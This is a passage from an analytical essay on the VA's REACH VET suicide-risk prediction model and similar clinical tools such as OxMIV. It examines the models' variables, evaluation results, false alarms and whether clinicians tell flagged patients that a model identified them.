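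The first version of the model used 381 variables. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard researcher, helped the VA cut them to 61. He explained in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that accuracy rises as variables are added, levels off and then starts to fall. The 61 included recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, certain drugs, and diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder. Some patients would be surprised to be flagged. An official at one facility told GAO that the model had flagged newly diagnosed cancer patients because they had spent so much time in hospital.

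### Why the 2025 version counts sexual trauma

In 2024 the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained documents about the model's 61 variables. Its investigation, published by The Markup as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), reported that the model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. When VA staff ask about military sexual trauma, about 1 in 3 women and 1 in 50 men say they have experienced it.

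Matthew Miller, who then ran the VA's suicide prevention work, said the VA had considered military sexual trauma as a variable and dropped it because other variables predicted suicide better. That may well be true, but it may still be a poor reason to leave it out. Only about 7% of the veterans flagged in the programme's first two years were women. If women made up a similarly small share of the deaths used to build the model, a variable that strongly predicted suicide among women could add almost nothing to the model's overall accuracy.

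Senators then proposed a law that would require the VA to include risk factors weighted for women (Government Executive, 2024). The VA began using a new version, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025, according to slides by the VA researcher John McCarthy (in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*). It includes both missing factors.

The new version is much harder to describe to a patient. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, it combines several models, uses 650 predictors, finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. The old version's 61 variables are listed in GAO's report, and a clinician could go through the relevant ones in a few minutes, which nobody could do with 650.

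The change also gives some patients a new reason to want to be told about the model. If a woman told a VA nurse during trauma screening that she was raped in the army, her answer may now count towards a suicide score, and she has no way of guessing this. All evaluations of REACH VET so far concern the older model.

### From a list to a telephone call

Every VA facility has a REACH VET coordinator, who has a week to find a clinician for each newly flagged veteran, usually the one who knows the veteran best. The clinician then has another week to check the record for gaps in care, contact the veteran, discuss what more the VA could offer, and write a note. *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program*, an account by people involved in running it, explains that the programme recommends steps such as a safety plan but requires no particular treatment, because there is little evidence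 about what helps people whom a model has flagged.

Clinicians do not have to repeat all this when the model flags the same veteran again. GAO counted 351,234 flags between February 2017 and June 2021, and 72% of them were for veterans the model had flagged before. It flagged more than 1,400 veterans over 20 times each. Staff at all seven facilities told GAO that they already knew most of the people on their lists, but about three quarters of the flagged veterans had not previously had the separate "high risk for suicide" marker that VA staff place on a record using their own judgement.

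The programme reported that clinicians had contacted 98% of flagged veterans by October 2020, but the measure behind that figure counts attempts, many of which fail. McCarthy's slides list attempts and successful contacts separately. In December 2018 clinicians tried to reach 86% of flagged veterans and succeeded with 71% of those, so they spoke to about 6 in 10 of all flagged veterans. By September 2021 they were reaching nearly 9 in 10.

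### Fewer recorded attempts, no fewer deaths

A before-and-after comparison would make almost any programme of this kind look effective. People often enter the top 0.1% of predicted risk because they have just attempted suicide or left a psychiatric ward, and many would have fewer crises over the next six months whatever the VA did.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to find the veterans it would have flagged. For both that period and the programme period, they also followed veterans who ranked just below the cut-off, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%. The table shows how the share of people with a recorded suicide attempt changed between the six months before they entered their group and the six months after.

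| Period | Top 0.1% | Just below the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2015, no programme | Down 7 points | Down 3 points | 4 points |
| 2017 to 2018, programme running | Down 10 points | Down 4 points | 6 points |

Without the comparison groups, the VA could have claimed a 10-point fall, but a 7-point fall had happened when there was no programme. The estimated effect of REACH VET is the gap between the two differences, which is 2 points. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points, which is the "5% reduction" the VA quotes. It means that 5 fewer people in every 100 had a recorded attempt, not that there were 5% fewer attempts.

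Oddly, adjusting for age and sex more than doubled the estimate, although the groups differed little in either. "Two to five fewer in every 100" is probably the fairest summary. The true benefit could be larger, because clinicians who pay closer attention to flagged veterans may learn of attempts that would otherwise go unrecorded.

Flagged veterans also completed slightly more outpatient appointments, and those without a recent safety plan were more likely to get one. Psychiatric admissions fell by about 8 for every 100 people relative to the comparison groups. This matters for disclosure because patients often fear that a flag will put them in hospital. The figure doesn't separate voluntary from forced admissions, so it cannot rule out that the flag led to detention for a few people.

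The programme showed no sign of an effect on deaths. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged veterans had died by suicide (28 in 10,000), compared with 92 of the 36,602 whom the model would have flagged before the programme began (25 in 10,000). *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the analysis to veterans flagged up to June 2021, followed them for up to two years, and also found no effect. The two-year data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer suicides to a quarter more.

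Suicide is so rare, even in this group, that the VA would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicides over a year. Dent and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that the programme may do less for the people most likely to die, who tend to be older men using more lethal methods. Either way, a clinician can tell a flagged veteran that people in the programme have fewer recorded suicide attempts, but has no evidence that it saves lives.

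### Seven per cent

One large VA health system looked at what its clinicians had done for the first 313 veterans on its lists. The clinicians had considered extra services for all of them and had contacted 207 (66%) as part of the review. They had recorded telling only 22 that a model had identified them as being at high risk, which is 7% of the 313 and about 1 in 9 of those contacted.

The staff who reported this offered three possible reasons. Clinicians may have told more veterans without writing it down. They may not have known how to explain a statistical risk. Or they may have thought that telling a particular patient would do harm. A better form would address the first problem and a script the second, but if the third reason is right, not telling the patient may have been sensible. A psychiatrist who already sees a veteran every fortnight may also see no reason to mention the model.

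Official accounts also differ on whether clinicians must tell veterans about their increased statistical risk. According to GAO, VA guidance requires it. The programme's own account says only that the VA recommended it, unless there was a reason not to.

Whatever the rule on telling veterans about the model, the VA did not track whether clinicians followed it. The account of the programme lists four monthly performance measures: whether the coordinator accepted the flagged veteran's name, whether the clinician did, whether the clinician reviewed the veteran's care, and whether anyone tried to contact the veteran. A facility could score 100% on all four without telling any veteran about the model. The 7% figure comes from one site early in the programme, and I know of no later count.

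The VA chose to show clinicians which items in a veteran's record had contributed to the flag, and describes this as transparency in its account of the programme. Kaiser Permanente Washington's staff card and the federal rule on record software also gave clinicians information that patients did not get.

In 2025, Miller described a more open conversation to Government Executive, in which a clinician would begin with something like "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide", offer resources and ask what the veteran thought. David Shulkin, a former head of the VA, recalled hearing that some veterans responded to a call with "How did you know that this was the worst time of my life?" Shulkin told the story as evidence that the programme works, but a truthful answer to the veterans' question would have to mention the model.

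### Three ways to say it

The VA responded to clinicians' uncertainty with training videos and a script for the call. In the script, the clinician introduces REACH VET by name, says that the veteran's record contains risk factors for outcomes such as hospital stays and death from illness or suicide, asks how the veteran is doing, and offers ideas for support.

Researchers then wrote two alternative scripts and gave all three to psychiatric inpatients at a large VA hospital, in varying order. The second script presents the flag as a screening result and says that such results do not apply to the vast majority of people the program identifies. The third names the items in the veteran's record that led to the flag, pauses for questions and asks for the veteran's ideas for lowering the risk.

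The researchers handed out 188 questionnaires and got 102 back. At least 69% of the veterans who replied found each script caring. The third script was the favourite of 42%, the VA's own script of 29% and the statistical one of 28%, but these differences could be due to chance. Some who chose the VA's script liked how short it was, and some who chose the statistical one thought it less alarming. When the veterans imagined having the conversation with their favourite script, 78% disagreed that they would feel hopeless afterwards and seven people agreed. In the same exercise, 17% thought they would feel that the clinician was only doing a job.

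Most of the advice they gave clinicians was to be patient, listen and be sincere. A few people worried about the computer's role. One warned against frightening a veteran because of a program's calculations, and another thought the VA should keep appointments free for people who had just had a call prompted by the program.

This is encouraging, but the veterans were reacting to imagined calls, and nobody knew whether the model had flagged any of them. They were already in hospital, where a remark about suicide risk is less of a shock than it would be in everyday life. The researchers also excluded people too psychotic, manic or confused to fill in the form. If real calls had the same effect, seven hopeless people out of about a hundred would be a lot in a programme that flags thousands of veterans a month.

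The scripts have different faults as information for patients. The VA's version groups suicide with illness and hospital stays. Flagged veterans also have higher rates of illness and hospital stays, but the model was built to predict suicide, and a veteran could hang up thinking the call was about general health. The third script explains the flag but doesn't indicate that it might be a false alarm. It could also cause harm if the clinician names a medicine as a risk factor and the veteran stops taking it.

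Only the statistical script mentions false alarms, and its claim is accurate. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, ran the 61-variable model on records from five months of 2018. On average it flagged 6,276 veterans a month, of whom 5.2% attempted or died by suicide within 30 days. Only three or four of the 6,276 died by suicide, and 98.1% of the veterans who died by suicide were not on the list. Veterans reported understanding the programme less well with the statistical script than with the third one, but nobody checked whether any of the scripts gave them an accurate idea of their risk.

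### A flag at an appointment

Kaiser Permanente Washington used its model, which flagged the top 5%, differently. Its pilot covered only patients who already had an appointment at one mental health clinic, and a flag prompted the clinician to ask a standard set of questions about suicide. *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care* (Richards, Yarborough and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as an addition to existing suicide prevention practices.

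McCarthy's slides report that 72% of suicides in the VA were among patients who had screened negative on the PHQ-9 question about suicidal thoughts, which gives clinics another reason to want a source besides patients' own answers. Models also miss most deaths, and the VA's model misses a larger share than the questionnaire does, partly because it flags so few people.

What staff told patients probably depended a good deal on the setting. A clinician who telephones a veteran unexpectedly has to give a reason for calling, and the VA's script includes one. Questions about suicide need no explanation at a mental health appointment, and most of the patients whom Yarborough and colleagues interviewed had no complaint about them. Not mentioning the model spares patients a frightening label, but it also lets a clinic use the model for years without anyone having to explain it.

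### A percentage for violence

Telling patients that a program has estimated their risk of hurting somebody else is more awkward than telling them about a suicide flag. Two English services for people with a first episode of psychosis, in Oxfordshire and Buckinghamshire, tried out such a program, OxMIV, in 2020 and 2021. It uses 16 items, such as age and past drug misuse, to estimate the chance that a person will be violent within 12 months, and returns a percentage and a rating of "low" or "increased". In an earlier test in similar services, its specificity was 66%, so it would give an "increased" rating to about a third of the people who would not go on to be violent.

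*Use of a violence risk prediction tool* (Whiting, Glogowska and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians used OxMIV 141 times in a year, in around 65% of new assessments. They said it had helped in most cases, especially if they were already worried about violence, but it rarely changed what they did. Even among the patients at highest risk, only about one in five got extra support as a result, such as help with drug use. Clinicians liked that the tool tended to agree with them, which made it easy to accept. But a tool that mostly confirms a clinician's opinion does little to protect a patient if that opinion is wrong.

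The clinicians saw OxMIV as something to fill in after the appointment, and preferred to involve patients in planning the support that followed. The nine patients and three carers interviewed said they would have been happy to take part in the scoring. They thought a set list of questions could make it easier to talk openly about violence, and they cared most about whether the result led to any help. Carers also thought a low percentage could reassure families, who often worry about violence when psychosis begins.

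These interviews provide little evidence about how it feels to be told your own score. The researchers had trouble finding patients with direct experience of the tool, so they asked about it in general terms. They also struggled to recruit anyone with a significant history of violence, partly, they suspect, because clinicians hesitated to invite them. Clinicians reported no problem with stigma, but the people most likely to feel it were largely missing from the interviews. Seena Fazel, who helped to develop OxMIV, co-wrote the study.

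### Does a flag only open a conversation?

Clinical guidelines in several countries seem to reject this way of working. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England, told staff in its 2022 guideline on self-harm not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment or discharged. Spittal and colleagues reviewed suicide-risk models and found no reason to change such advice.

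The programmes' standard reply is that a flag does not decide anything. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* reports that VA official Evan Carey told Congress that a person either contacts the veteran or first reviews the information and decides whether to make contact. Any conversation that follows has no set script, and the veteran can turn down whatever the VA offers.

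REACH VET requires no particular treatment, and psychiatric admissions went down. Clinicians using OxMIV mostly carried on as they had planned. The programmes also don't send people home because of a low score, which is the practice that worries guideline writers most. A veteran who is not flagged still gets the VA's ordinary suicide screening at least once a year. The remaining danger is that staff relax when no flag appears, as clinicians did in the experiments with withheld predictions.

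But the list does allocate staff time. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep trying veterans who did not respond. Kessler's criticism of the programme is entirely about how it allocates that time. The top 0.1% account for only 2% to 3% of suicides among VA patients, and Kessler argues that the same effort directed at people who have recently left hospital, chosen with a different model, would reach three times as many of those who go on to die by suicide. Kessler is developing that model and so has a stake in the comparison.

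The claim that a flag starts a conversation is the weaker part of the reply. At the end of 2018, four in ten flagged veterans had not been reached at all. At the one site that counted, clinicians recorded telling 7% of patients why they were getting in touch, and patients in the Kaiser Permanente pilot did not know the reason either. The reply would be much stronger if patients could object that the program was wrong about them, which they can do only after hearing about it.

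### What nobody compared

The Kaiser Permanente pilot and the English OxMIV project had no control group, so they cannot show whether the flagged patients would have had the same questions, support or outcomes without a model. They can only show that clinicians managed to use one and what they thought of it. Recorded attempts among veterans fell by 7 points before REACH VET existed, which is a good reason to be careful with any improvement seen after a flag.

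McCarthy and colleagues did not randomly assign veterans to REACH VET or the comparison groups. In 2018, halfway through the period they studied, the VA introduced standard suicide screening across its hospitals and clinics. If screening helped the highest-risk veterans more than those just below the cut-off, some of the benefit measured for REACH VET would have come from screening. The researchers also could not separate the effects of the programme's parts, so the fall in attempts might come from the review of the veteran's care, the telephone call or the new safety plan.

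The VA's existing records, even if perfectly filled in, could not show whether telling veterans about the flag helped or harmed them, because clinicians chose whom to tell. They presumably told the veterans who seemed likely to take it well and not those who seemed fragile, so the veterans who were told would probably have done better anyway.
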